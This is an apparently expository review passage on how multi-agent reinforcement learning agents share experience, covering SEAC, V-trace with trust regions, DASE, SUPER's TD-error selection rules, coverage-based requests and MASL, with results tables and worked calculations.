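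In the warehouse, SEAC's returns began to rise after roughly 1/N of the steps that independent learners needed, where N is the number of agents. This matches the speedup in Whitehead's analysis for equally ignorant agents, although a SEAC agent also trains on N times as much data per update. The hyperparameters are unlikely to have favoured SEAC, because Christianos and colleagues tuned them only for independent learners in the warehouse and used the same ones for all three methods.

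The comparison with other algorithms is less convincing. MADDPG, which gives each agent a critic that takes all agents' observations and actions as input, matched SEAC in predator-prey with a score of 2.04. QMIX, which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team, scored 0.79 ± 0.31 in cooperative foraging but 0.00 in both warehouses. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Christianos and colleagues voted against acceptance because the baselines seemed too weak, and pointed out that MADDPG and QMIX could also have reused data by swapping identical agents.

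*MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) partly supports the reviewer's suspicion. With default settings, its algorithms learned nothing in the warehouse after 2 million steps, but a tuned QMIX reached a return of 2.10 in a small warehouse with four robots after 20 to 30 million steps. The zeros are therefore not due to a limit of QMIX itself. The tuned return is still far below SEAC's 23.96, though the two studies may have measured returns differently.

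### Do agents do better because they improve together?

Christianos and colleagues suggest that SEAC reaches higher final returns because its agents all learn from each other's discoveries and so improve at similar rates. In the larger warehouse, robots that trained independently learned at different speeds, and the slowest finished with the lowest return. A robot that learns early delivers the requested shelves before the others can, so the others rarely get a reward to learn from. In foraging, an early learner turns to food that it can collect alone, because its partners are still wandering. A predator can't practise a joint capture with a partner that doesn't know how to approach the prey, and a marine that fights alone learns that fighting isn't worthwhile.

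These observations fit the explanation but don't establish it, and a reviewer of the paper by Christianos and colleagues called the analysis somewhat "circumstantial". Sharing could raise returns for another reason, such as better exploration, and make the agents' progress more equal as a side effect. An experiment could test this by equalising progress without sharing data, for instance by reserving a quarter of the requests for each robot.

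Agents with a single policy improve at exactly the same rate, yet they did worse than independent learners in both warehouses in the table, so equal progress cannot be the whole explanation. Christianos and colleagues add that agents need some freedom to behave differently. SEAC's agents start with different random weights, and each gets a bonus for randomness in its own policy, so their policies can diverge. Christianos later summarized the work in *Collaborative Training of Multiple Autonomous Agents* and described SEAC as a middle ground between separate and fully shared parameters.

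SEAC's importance ratios were mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, which suggests that the policies diverged only moderately. But the ratios came from one agent in a two-robot warehouse, so they are weak evidence about larger teams or other tasks.

Another reviewer of Christianos and colleagues' paper was surprised that the method worked, having expected the ratios to shrink towards zero as agents specialised. They didn't, probably because training on the same data keeps the policies similar, so the ratios stay near 1 and the shared data stays usable. The reviewer accepted that similar policies can differ enough to be useful, but noted that SEAC will only produce similar ones. This limits SEAC on tasks that reward very different roles.

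If the policies are similar, the exact value of λ should matter little. Christianos and colleagues found similar returns over a wide range of values, but performance fell towards that of independent learning as λ approached 0.

### Sharing between Q-learners

Sharing is simpler with Q-learning because its one-step update needs no importance ratio. In the version that Christianos and colleagues tested, each of the N agents has its own Q-network and replay buffer. A training batch of M transitions contains M/N from each buffer, and every network trains on the same batch. Each agent thus trains on as much data as an independent Q-learner, but only 1/N of that data comes from its own experience.

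They tested this on one warehouse task and one foraging task, again with five seeds. In the warehouse, sharing made the results much less variable but did not significantly change the average return. In foraging, it significantly raised the average return, and the best evaluation was better than SEAC's. Both Q-learning methods varied more between runs than the actor-critic methods.

Christianos and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the instability of off-policy learning with deep networks. The fixed batch size could also explain them. A SEAC agent adds its partners' data to its own, whereas a Q-learner in a team of four replaces three quarters of its own data in each batch with its partners'. Sharing didn't help in Souza and colleagues' pole-balancing experiment either.

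### A shared replay buffer for actor-critic agents

SEAC uses each transition once, just after the agents collect it. A shared replay buffer would let agents reuse the data many times, but much of it would then come from policies very different from the learner's. Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019) studied this problem in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*, using agents from a hyperparameter sweep, which trains the same algorithm with several settings to find the best. The agents all faced the same task, but each trained in its own copy of the environment, so they had no partners whose behaviour could make the data misleading.

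Returns that span many steps are difficult to correct because the exact correction multiplies the importance ratios of all the actions along the way. Schmitt and colleagues used 19-step sequences for Atari games. Over that length, a ratio of 1.5 at every step gives a product of about 2,200, and a ratio of 0.5 gives about 0.000002. As a result, a few sequences dominate training and most have almost no effect.

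V-trace, a correction that other researchers introduced in 2018, limits this by capping each ratio, usually at 1. Its estimate of the return is

V(s₀) + Σₖ γᵏ (c₀ c₁ … cₖ₋₁) ρₖ δₖ

where δₖ is the TD error k steps later, and c and ρ are capped importance ratios. The cap keeps the products small but introduces a bias, which Schmitt and colleagues illustrate with a choice between two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
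|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 5 |
| Sender's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Learner's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Importance ratio | 0.56 | 5 |
| Ratio with a cap of 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Effective value in the learner's update | 2 | 1 |

The sender rarely tries action 2, and a ratio of 5 would correct for that. The cap gives action 2 only a fifth of the weight it should have, so the update pushes the learner towards the worse action, however much data the sender provides.

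The learner's own fresh data has ratios of 1, so the cap doesn't affect it. If this data makes up a share α of the batch, and the learner's and sender's data cover this situation equally often, the effective value of action 2 becomes 5α + 1(1 − α), which exceeds 2 when α is above one quarter. As the learner comes to prefer action 2, the cap discounts the sender's records of that action further, and the share of fresh data the learner needs rises towards one third.

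How much fresh data a real task needs depends on how different the policies are and how much the actions differ in value. On DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in simulated 3-D worlds, one fresh transition for every seven replayed ones was enough for stable learning when each agent replayed only its own past. With replayed data alone, performance dropped sharply. (SEAC agents always train on their own fresh data, which makes up a quarter of the transitions in a team of four.)

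Fresh data was not enough when agents with different settings shared a buffer. They did worse than agents with no replay at all, and raising the cap did not solve the problem. Schmitt and colleagues therefore added a trust region, a rule for ignoring data from policies too different from the learner's:

1. For each replayed state, the learner takes the smaller of its own and the sender's probability for every action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With a cap of 1, this is the policy whose value V-trace actually estimates.
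2. It measures how far its own policy is from that one with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
3. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the learner skips the transition, and multi-step returns from earlier states stop there.

Suppose the learner chooses left and right with probability 0.5 each, and the sender chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The smaller probabilities for each action are 0.5 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.56 and 0.44, and the divergence is about 0.006. If the learner instead goes left 90% of the time and the sender goes right 90% of the time, both smaller probabilities are 0.1, which rescale to 0.5 each. V-trace would estimate the value of choosing left and right equally often, and the divergence is about 0.37. A threshold between 0.006 and 0.37 keeps the first sender's data and rejects the second's.

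The second pair of policies is the one in the Left/Right game, so with a suitable threshold, agent A would reject B's records and keep its own role. But the rule compares only the sender's and the learner's policies, so it would accept records from an agent that acts like the learner but has a very different partner.

Sharing helped when training used the trust region. On 57 Atari games, Schmitt and colleagues ran sweeps of nine agents and reported the best agent's median score, where 100% is the score of a human expert. After 50 million steps per agent, the score was 370% with a shared buffer and 233% with separate ones. The gain was much smaller on DMLab-30, where the median score was 97.2% with sharing and 95.4% without. A single agent with well-tuned settings reached 431% on Atari after 200 million steps. The shared sweep took 540 million steps in total, or 60 million per agent, to reach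 423%, so sharing is worthwhile mainly for someone who has to run the sweep anyway.

Agents with memory need records longer than a single transition. The agents on DMLab-30 had recurrent networks, whose internal state summarises what they have seen so far, and one agent may not be able to use another's internal state. Schmitt and colleagues stored whole episodes so that the receiving agent could run its own network from the start of the episode and compute its own state.

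*Off Policy Correction For Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* applied V-trace to agents that interact and found that importance sampling was a key factor in the method's performance. It also scaled well as more workers collected data.

### Policies without action probabilities

Robots with continuous controls often use deterministic policies, which choose one exact action, such as a particular torque at each joint. Such a policy has no action probabilities, so an importance ratio is impossible to compute. Saglam, Cicek and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Robust Experience Sharing for Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compare the actions themselves. Their method, DASE, processes the part of each training batch that came from other agents as follows:

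1. The learner runs its own policy on the recorded states and subtracts its actions from the ones the senders took.
2. It summarises the differences with a normal distribution, using their mean and covariance.
3. It compares this with a distribution centred on zero whose spread matches the random noise that agents add to explore. A measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the distance ρ.
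4. It multiplies the weight of every external transition in the batch by e^(−ρ).

If the senders' actions differ from the learner's only by exploration noise, ρ is close to 0 and the data gets almost full weight. At ρ = 1 the weight is 0.37. The standard Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, which would keep the weight at 0.5 or above. Saglam and colleagues let ρ grow without limit, which implies that they use a different version of the measure.

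This weight reduces the influence of unfamiliar data but, unlike an importance ratio, doesn't correct action frequencies. Because the entire external batch gets one weight, a few useful transitions among many dissimilar ones lose most of their influence. Saglam and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect most of a batch to come from policies close to the learner's.

Their agents also trained in separate copies of the task. With a buffer of 100,000 transitions, averaged over ten trials, the results were as follows:

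| Task | Two agents, weighted | Two agents, unweighted | Ten agents, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,123 | 818 | 5,877 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,375 | 8,329 | 13,625 |
| LunarLander | 284 | −8 | 327 |
| Swimmer | 144 | 66 | 165 |

Without the weights, training did not converge. Saglam and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation error, in which the value network makes unrealistic estimates for actions that its data doesn't cover. The learner keeps choosing those actions because their estimated values are too high. Christianos and colleagues trained discrete Q-learners on shared data without any weights, and training did not collapse. One reason may be that these learners chose among a handful of actions, which the data could cover much better than a continuous range.

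The collapse is still surprising, since both agents used the same algorithm on the same task. Replay always includes data from an agent's own older policies, and these agents normally learn despite this. The explanation holds only if the two agents' policies differed in a way that an agent's current and past policies do not.

Adding agents improved returns modestly but required much more experience and training time. Going from two agents to ten raised the return on Ant by 15%, with five times as much experience. Two agents took 2.7 times as long to train as one when Saglam and colleagues ran them as separate processes, and almost five times as long when they ran them as threads.

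### Work since 2025

SEAC has become a standard training method. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), for example, used it to produce policies for foraging, warehouse, rescue and door-opening tasks, with up to 400 million training steps. *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended shared experience to actions that combine a discrete choice with continuous settings, such as which way to kick a ball and how hard. It tested groups of three, five and ten agents, but the method combines their choices into one action, so the agents don't act separately. Researchers have also used importance ratios to train language models on one another's rollouts, and *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) develops this practice further. *Novelty-Gated Experience Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement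 Learning*, by Kota, Fan and colleagues, changes which transitions agents share rather than how they train on them.

*Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Shitanda, Omura and colleagues, 2026) builds on SAPG, a method in which one leader and several followers practise a robotics task in separate simulations. The followers train on their own data, while the leader also trains on theirs, weighted by importance ratios. The followers are supposed to explore more widely than the leader could alone, but nothing stops their policies from drifting so far from the leader's that their data becomes useless to it.

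Shitanda and colleagues measured the loss with the effective sample size, which for ratios w₁ to wₙ is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Four records with ratios of 1 have an effective size of 4. If the ratios are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective size is about 1.2, because one record supplies nearly all the weight. In a simulated robot-hand task, the effective size under SAPG was 2% of the number of samples. SAPG's ratios differed from 1 by 0.89 on average, whereas most of SEAC's were within 0.5 of 1.

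Shitanda and colleagues kept the followers close to the leader by adding a penalty based on the KL divergence, whereas the trust region filters out distant data. They proved that the average difference between the ratios and 1 is at most √(2 × KL), so a small divergence keeps the ratios near 1 on average. In the same task, the effective sample size rose to between 76% and 94%, depending on the strength of the penalty. Policies that are too similar would explore the same things, so the complete method also rewards followers for behaving in ways that let a classifier tell them apart.

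The new method scored significantly higher than SAPG on four of six manipulation tasks and about the same on the other two. The largest difference was in a task where two robot arms reorient an object. SAPG scored 5.1 there and the new method 35.3. A third method, which trained its policies side by side without combining their data, scored 26.4. The third method also adjusted its own settings during training, which may explain some of its lead over SAPG, but the result suggests that importance ratios alone did not make data from distant policies worth using.

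The followers in the new method never train on one another's data. Shitanda and colleagues kept this restriction because, in an earlier test of SAPG, having all the agents learn from each other made their policies too similar. SEAC's agents also all learn from each other, and their policies stayed similar too. They still got better results in the warehouse, but in a search for new solutions, similar policies can remove the reason for having several agents.

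## Choosing which experiences to send and how many

In SEAC, every agent receives every transition and adjusts that transition's weight during training. Agents can also send fewer transitions, which reduces communication and leaves more room in the receiver's replay buffer for its own data. Choosing which transitions to send is difficult because the sender doesn't know what the receiver has yet to learn.

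### Selection criteria

Suppose the second warehouse robot has made many deliveries and the first has made none. The second robot can send one of four records, and the table gives the size of each record's TD error for each robot.

| Record | Sender's TD error | Receiver's TD error | Similar records the receiver already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving along the main aisle | 0.1 | 0.1 | Hundreds |
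| Turning round in an empty corner | 0.1 | 0.3 | None |
| Delivering a box | 0.5 | 10 | None |
| Hitting a pallet that the receiver knows about | 6 | 0.2 | Dozens |

The delivery is clearly the experience to send, but random selection would rarely pick it because a robot spends most of its day driving along aisles. Choosing by the sender's TD error would pick the pallet. The sender can calculate this error by itself, so the criterion adds almost no overhead, but it assumes that an experience with a high error for the sender would also have a high error for the receiver. That is plausible if both are beginners, but much less so if one is an expert.

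Ranking experiences by the receiver's own TD error would select the delivery, but to calculate that error, either the receiver has to see all the candidates or the sender needs a copy of the receiver's network. Choosing experiences that fill gaps in the receiver's coverage requires only a short description of what the receiver has already seen, but this method can't distinguish the delivery from the empty corner. Choosing experiences near a reward would also select the delivery, along with the steps that led to it. Tan's hunters chose episodes this way in 1993. Under this rule, agents send nothing until one of them earns a reward, and they never send useful records of failure.

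### SUPER's three rules

SUPER adds one step to DQN. After collecting a few new transitions and storing them in its own buffer, each agent copies some of them into every other agent's buffer. Each agent then trains on a batch from its own buffer as usual. The designer sets a target bandwidth β, the fraction of its transitions that an agent should send. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which transitions to send, all based on the size of the sender's TD error compared with its last 1,500 errors.

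The quantile rule sends a transition if its error is among the largest in that window. At β = 0.1, the error must be at least as large as the 150th largest of the 1,500.

The Gaussian rule saves memory by keeping only the mean μ and the variance σ² of recent errors. As printed, it sends a transition if

|TD error| > μ + c σ²

where c is the point on a standard normal distribution with a fraction β of the distribution above it. For β = 0.01, c is 2.33. This definition of c calls for the standard deviation σ instead of the variance. The paper's own discussion of the rule speaks of the standard deviation, and Kleiner and Vachal (2024), in *Generalizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the formula with σ. (Theirs was a student project that tried to reproduce SUPER but lacked the computing power to get usable results.)

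Using σ² instead of σ makes the choice of which transitions to share depend on the scale of the rewards. With a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold for β = 0.01 is 1.36 with σ and 0.78 with σ². If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the threshold with σ also grows tenfold, to 13.6, and the same transitions pass, but the threshold with σ² rises to about 60, and hardly any transitions pass.

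In the experiments, the Gaussian rule sent far more experiences than intended when the target bandwidth was low, and its actual bandwidth never fell much below 0.01. Using the variance in place of the standard deviation σ would cause this overshoot when σ is below 1. The correct formula would also cause it if extreme TD errors were more common than in a normal distribution, so the overshoot is not enough to tell which formula the experiments used.

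The stochastic rule sends transition i with probability

min(1, β pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α)

where p is the size of the TD error, α is a chosen exponent and the sum covers the window. This formula has a factor missing. The fractions pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α add up to 1 over the window, so the probabilities add up to β. At β = 0.1 an agent would send about one transition in 15,000, when the target is one in ten. Multiplying by the window length of 1,500 fixes this. The measured bandwidth of the stochastic rule was close to its target, so the program behind the results must have included the factor in some form.

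### What SUPER achieved

The main tests used three grid games. In Pursuit, eight pursuers chase 30 randomly moving evaders. When two or more pursuers surround an evader, each of those pursuers earns 5 points, and every pursuer loses 0.1 points per step. In Battle, two teams of six fight each other, and an attack earns 0.2 points and a kill earns 5. In Adversarial-Pursuit, four predators chase eight prey, and each prey loses a point whenever a predator tags it.

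In Battle and Adversarial-Pursuit, only one team learned and shared experiences, and it played against opponents with fixed, pre-trained policies. The table gives the sharing team's total reward per episode, with standard deviations, at a target bandwidth of 0.1. The Pursuit results are from 800,000 steps of training and the others from 300,000.

| Method | Pursuit | Battle | Adversarial-Pursuit |
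|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 181.4 ± 4.2 | 9.5 ± 0.9 | −719.8 ± 66.8 |
| SUPER, quantile | 454.6 ± 5.9 | 17.1 ± 2.7 | −506.3 ± 35.0 |
| SUPER, Gaussian | 373.6 ± 9.2 | 16.3 ± 3.4 | −480.4 ± 15.8 |
| SUPER, stochastic | 266.4 ± 85.5 | 7.4 ± 5.6 | −582.6 ± 15.2 |
| Sharing everything | 148.3 ± 9.2 | 9.3 ± 6.6 | −568.9 ± 40.8 |
| Parameter sharing | −139.0 ± 121.1 | 15.2 ± 8.6 | −268.8 ± 60.1 |
| SEAC | 32.5 ± 70.3 | −2.7 ± 0.03 | −993.4 ± 120.2 |
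| MADDPG | −342.2 ± 4.1 | −10.3 ± 0.0 | −1,071.7 ± 8.6 |

In Pursuit, teams using the quantile rule earned two and a half times the reward of independent learners. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported nearly the same totals in an earlier extended abstract, 180.7 for independent learners and 450.5 with the rule, and SUPER also did better than QMIX there. In Battle, the rule's advantage was largest halfway through training. After 150,000 steps, the team using it scored 5.5, while independent learners scored −19.0.

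The most informative comparison is with sharing every transition, because it uses the same algorithm and changes only what the agents send. Sharing everything did slightly worse than no sharing in Pursuit and about the same in Battle. Sharing a small, randomly chosen fraction of transitions also brought no significant gain in either game. The benefit therefore depended on both sending few transitions and choosing those with large errors.

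Adversarial-Pursuit fits this pattern less well. Sharing everything reduced the prey's losses from 720 to 569, most of the way to the quantile rule's 506. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call the situation in that game "more nuanced" and highly dependent on training time. They also cite Christianos and colleagues' Q-learners as evidence that indiscriminate sharing doesn't work, but those agents gained significantly in foraging. Sending everything is evidently a poor default for Q-learners, but it can still work better than sending nothing.

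SUPER's lead over SEAC is weaker evidence about selection, because on-policy methods like SEAC usually need more experience than DQN. Independent DQN agents beat SEAC in all three games without sharing anything. In a longer run of Pursuit, SEAC caught up after about 8 million steps, ten times as many as SUPER had needed.

Parameter sharing clearly beat SUPER in Adversarial-Pursuit, with roughly half the losses. It matched SUPER in Battle and did far worse in Pursuit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues attribute the Pursuit result to the pursuers' need for different roles. The prey in Adversarial-Pursuit are all trying to avoid the same predators, so they probably have less need to differ, and one network trained on everyone's data would suit them well. Parameter sharing is therefore a serious alternative to exchanging transitions when a central learner is available and the agents have the same job.

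The stochastic rule was the weakest of the three, although in ordinary prioritized replay random sampling usually beats always taking the largest errors. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that this is because a sender considers each transition only once. Suppose a capture has an error ten times as large as all the others in the window. With an exponent of 0.6 and β = 0.1, the stochastic rule sends it with a probability of about 0.4, so it usually never reaches the other agents. In a replay buffer, a transition that isn't sampled in one draw can still be sampled in the next. They also suggest that a shared transition has to be selected at random twice, first by the sender and then by the receiver's prioritized replay.

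SUPER also outperformed independent learners in three games from the Melting Pot collection: one in which players who cooperate can mine a more valuable resource, a coordination game, and a stag hunt, in which a large prize requires cooperation and a small one does not. It did the same in a two-player version of the Atari game Space Invaders, after some changes to make the players' records interchangeable. The game draws each player in a fixed colour, so the experimenters added a bar to the screen showing which player the agent controls, and they shuffled the agents between the players in each episode. They also linked two single-player games to check that these changes had not favoured SUPER.

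The ranking held with a simpler version of DQN, with other learning rates and exploration settings, and when the opposing team was also learning. In the main games, the experimenters tuned the settings for independent learners and reused them for SUPER, which, if anything, favours the baseline. However, they did only a few runs, reported as three in one place in the paper and five in others.

### Bandwidth and the replay buffer

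Gerstgrasser and colleagues varied the bandwidth in Pursuit from 0.0001 to 1. With the quantile rule, final performance peaked at bandwidths between 0.01 and 0.1. Even very low bandwidths noticeably improved performance early in training.

Simple arithmetic shows what happens to a receiver as the bandwidth rises. With n agents, each one receives (n − 1)β transitions for every transition of its own. Once its buffer is full, the share that came from others is

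(n − 1)β / (1 + (n − 1)β)

Each of the eight pursuers has a buffer with 120,000 slots. The last column of the table estimates how many times an agent trains on a transition before the buffer discards it. The estimate assumes, in line with the paper's pseudocode and settings, that each agent trains on one batch of 32 transitions after every four steps.

| Bandwidth | Received share of the buffer | Own transitions in the buffer | Average uses per transition |
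|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 120,000 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 6.5% | 112,000 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 70,600 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 26,700 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 87.5% | 15,000 | 1 |

With full sharing, a pursuer's buffer goes back only 15,000 steps, or 30 full-length episodes, instead of 240 episodes. Its training batches are no larger than before, so it also uses each transition an eighth as often. These two effects could explain why sharing everything doesn't help even though every record is valid. But they cannot fully explain it, because sharing a small random selection left most of the buffer unchanged and still brought no gain.

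The table probably understates the influence of received transitions at low bandwidths. SUPER's agents use prioritized replay with an exponent of 0.6, and the quantile rule sends only transitions with large errors. If the receiver's errors on these are five times as large as on its own transitions, it replays each one about 2.6 times as often. Received transitions would then make up about 65% of its training data instead of 41% at β = 0.1, and 16% instead of 6.5% at β = 0.01. This oversampling may explain how so few shared transitions can affect learning, but it also makes surprising events look more common than they are.

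The best bandwidth almost certainly depends on the number of agents. At β = 0.1, an agent in a team of 100 would fill 91% of its buffer with other agents' transitions, more than a pursuer does under full sharing. To keep the share at 41%, the designer would have to lower β to about 0.007. The larger team could also use bigger buffers, or each agent could send to a few partners instead of everyone. SUPER's published tests don't cover this, as no sharing team in the three main games had more than eight agents.

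Some designers would accept slightly worse performance to reduce communication. In *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, which deals with mobile networks, agents that shared 75% less experience reached 98% of the spectral efficiency of full sharing. Spectral efficiency is the amount of data a network carries per unit of radio spectrum. Unlike in Pursuit, full sharing still performed slightly better, so the reason to share selectively was that it required less communication.

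### Filling gaps in the receiver's coverage

In their 2019 experiments, Souza and colleagues let the receiving agent request the experiences it lacked. Each agent balanced a pole on its own cart by pushing the cart left or right. An episode lasted at most 200 steps and earned 1 point per step. An agent completed the task when it earned at least 199 points in ten consecutive episodes. Agents that had not done so within 1,000 episodes counted as failures and received a score of 1,000.

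In coverage-based sharing, which the paper calls Focused ES, an exchange takes place after every episode:

1. The receiver divides the range of each of its four measurements (the position and speed of the cart and of the pole) into bins, and counts its records for each combination of bins and action.
2. It posts a request that marks every combination with ten records or fewer.
3. The sender searches its own buffer for transitions that match the request and sends up to 128 of them, chosen at random.

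The table gives the results for pairs of agents, with 100 agents per method. The methods in the last three rows use prioritized replay, so their baseline is 300 episodes instead of 318.

| Method | Mean episodes needed | Failed agents |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 318 | 0 |
| Random sharing | 318 | 0 |
| Coverage-based sharing | 154 | 0 |
| No sharing, prioritized replay | 300 | 0 |
| Sharing by TD error, prioritized replay | 460 | 26 |
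| Coverage and TD error, prioritized replay | 207 | 5 |

Coverage-based sharing halved the number of training episodes. Most of the variation between runs came from the last stage of training, when an agent that can already score about 175 learns to reach 200 reliably. Agents that shared by coverage finished this stage sooner. This is likely because an agent close to success keeps seeing the same few situations, while its partner's buffer contains recoveries from positions the agent rarely reaches.

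The method suits a task with four measurements, where ten bins for each and two actions give 20,000 combinations to count. With 20 measurements there would be 2 × 10²⁰ combinations, almost all of them empty, so the request would cover almost any experience. For camera images or large grids, agents would need a learned summary of the situation before counting. Kota and colleagues' novelty-gated sharing also makes novelty a condition for sharing.

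### Why TD error worked in one study and failed in the other

Sharing by TD error raised the mean number of episodes from 300 to 460 because it prevented 26 of the 100 agents from ever balancing the pole reliably, and each of these failures counted as 1,000 episodes. The other 74 agents averaged 270 episodes, a little below the baseline, though this comparison favors them because it excludes the slowest agents from the sharing group but not from the baseline. Most agents therefore learned about as fast with sharing as in the baseline.

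Souza and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how a prioritized buffer handles new records. It gives each one the highest priority so that the agent trains on it at least once. A steady supply of new records could then keep the agent from replaying its older ones before the buffer discards them. Received records also fill the buffer faster, so with full-length episodes, a buffer of 20,000 records replaces its contents in 61 episodes with sharing, compared with 100 without it.

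But the agents that combined coverage with TD error also received records at the highest priority, and they did better than the baseline. SUPER's receivers also used prioritized replay. So which records the agents sent, or how many, must also have contributed to the problem.

At β = 0.1, a SUPER agent sends 20 of the transitions from a 200-step episode, whereas Souza and colleagues' agents, once they had 128 transitions, sent that many after every episode, however short. If the pole fell after 20 steps, the receiver got more than six times as many transitions from its partner as it had just collected itself. Coverage-based requests can shrink as the receiver fills its gaps, which may be why the combined method was safer.

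A SUPER agent also considers sharing each transition only once, when it is new. Souza and colleagues' agents drew from their whole buffer after every episode, so they could send the same surprising record repeatedly. The buffer included received records, and the published procedure doesn't prevent an agent from sending these back to its partner, where they would again enter with the highest priority. Requests based on coverage limit such repeats because the receiver stops asking for records of a situation once it has enough.

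Finally, large TD errors tend to come from different events in the two tasks. In Pursuit, the biggest reward comes from a joint capture, which beginners seldom manage, so a large error often marks a success worth copying. In the cart task, every step earns the same 1 point until the pole falls. If an agent expects 50 more points and the pole falls, the TD error is 1 + 0 − 50 = −49, and no success can produce an error that large so suddenly. Sharing by TD error would therefore mainly spread records of falls, which beginners already have plenty of.

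Neither study tested these explanations. Sending random transitions to agents with prioritized replay and running SUPER's rule on the cart would help tell them apart. For now, TD error seems a reasonable guide to what to send where surprises are mostly rare successes, provided that agents send only a few transitions and send each one only once.

### More senders

Souza and colleagues also ran coverage-based sharing with up to ten agents. The median number of episodes was 254 for one agent, 111 for two and 99 for four. It rose to 112 with five agents, stayed between 108 and 114 up to nine, and reached 123 with ten. Ten agents still learned twice as fast as one, but more slowly than two.

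The limit of 128 transitions applied to each sender, with no limit on the total. An agent with nine partners could receive 1,152 transitions after an episode in which it had collected at most 200. At that rate, 85% of its buffer would come from others, compared with 39% for an agent with one partner, and the entire buffer would be replaced in about 15 episodes. The actual amounts may be lower, because a sender may not have 128 matching records. Souza and colleagues suggest that other agents' experience works like extra exploration, which stops helping beyond a certain amount.

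Most of the gain came from the first partner, perhaps because partners on the same task tend to supply the same missing experiences, leaving the third and fourth with little to add. Each partner also answered the receiver's request without knowing what the others were sending. Capping the total number of experiences received and dividing it among the senders would be an easy way to avoid the decline, though the study didn't include such a cap.

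### Letting the receiver choose

Lahire (2024), in *Samples Sharing and Prioritization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested choosing experiences by the receiver's own TD error, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues had proposed as a next step. The experiment used Pursuit with the same environment settings as SUPER. Before each update, an agent takes 32 random transitions from its own buffer and 32 from each of the other seven agents' buffers. It calculates its current TD error for all 256, then draws a training batch of 32 with probability proportional to the size of the error. Ordinary prioritized replay instead uses the error from the last time the agent trained on a transition, which may be out of date.

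Over ten runs of 800,000 steps, this method improved on independent learners by a large margin. Lahire calls the results preliminary, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from sharing. Drawing a large batch and keeping the transitions with the largest current errors was already known to speed up single agents. The experiment included independent learners, agents with one common network, and agents with separate networks that sampled uniformly from a common buffer, but not independent learners that applied the same selection to their own data. If those learners had improved just as much, the gain would be due to the selection rather than the sharing.

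Letting the receiver choose also requires much more communication. For each update, an agent has to look at 224 transitions from others, most of which it ignores. If agents update every four steps, a SUPER agent at β = 0.1 receives 2.8 transitions in the same time, or about one eightieth as many. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that senders could avoid this traffic by learning to predict each receiver's error, but they expect this to be difficult because the errors change whenever the receiver's policy does.

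A cheaper option is for the receiver to judge the sender instead of each record. The recent CCKS method by Zu and colleagues does this for action advice. Each teacher t gets a score of

Eₜ = −(difference in situation) × (teacher's indecision)

and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The difference in situation is the distance between the two agents' summaries of what they observe, and indecision is the entropy of the teacher's Q-values. In StarCraft and simulated football, agents that used the complete method learned faster than independent Q-learners, and leaving out either the summaries or the shared advice lowered the win rate somewhat.

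Multiplying the two factors can give more influence to a teacher whose situation is less relevant, if its entropy is low enough. A teacher at a distance of 0.5 with an entropy of 1 scores −0.5, while a teacher at a distance of 2 with an entropy of 0.2 scores −0.4, so the more distant teacher gets slightly more influence. A designer who wanted to weight shared transitions this way might prefer to set a maximum distance first.

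### Rewards that belong to the whole team

All the SUPER results above come from games in which each agent has its own reward. With a team reward, TD error can be a poor way to choose which experiences to send. Suppose both warehouse robots earn 10 whenever either of them delivers a box. If the first robot is driving along an empty aisle when its partner makes a delivery, it records a reward of 10 for driving. The TD error is large, so SUPER would rank this misleading record among the most valuable and send it to the partner.

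*Selective Learning for Sample-Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Sparse Reward Tasks* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way round this. When the team earns more than its current baseline, which is periodically raised to the best reward so far, the paper's method (MASL) tests which agents were responsible. Each agent in turn takes one step back while the others stay still. If the reward falls, that agent contributed, and MASL stores its trajectory in a buffer of valuable experience. In the warehouse, the reward would fall when the robot at the dock backed away but not when the one in the aisle did. The test takes at most one step per agent and runs at most once per episode. The agents don't train on the test steps.

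MASL's agents share a model trained on the recorded trajectories instead of exchanging the trajectories themselves. Given a valuable observation, the model predicts an earlier observation and action that could have led to it. It generates short sequences that end in success, and all the agents train to imitate them. One discovery can therefore yield several routes to the same goal, including routes that no agent has taken. However, the model's predictions can be wrong, a risk that sharing recorded transitions avoids.

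In a task where rovers had to explore areas in pairs, sequences of three steps worked best. One step gave too little guidance, and with ten steps the agents explored too little. Removing the sequences lowered the final reward.

| Task | MASL | Best other method | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource pools mined, five agents and five pools | 4.32 | 4.11 | 3.66 |
| Resource pools mined, eight agents and eight pools | 6.81 | 5.51 | 5.50 |
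| Areas explored, six rovers and three areas | 2.14 | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Areas explored, eight rovers and four areas | 3.05 | 2.60 | 1.34 |

MASL's advantage grew with team size. Its mining results were 8.8% better with five agents and 30.2% better with 20 than those of a version of MADDPG that randomly drops information from teammates. Shared experience was only part of the reason, because Chen and colleagues also limited each agent's critic to a few teammates with similar observations. In the rover task, this worked better than including all teammates or none.

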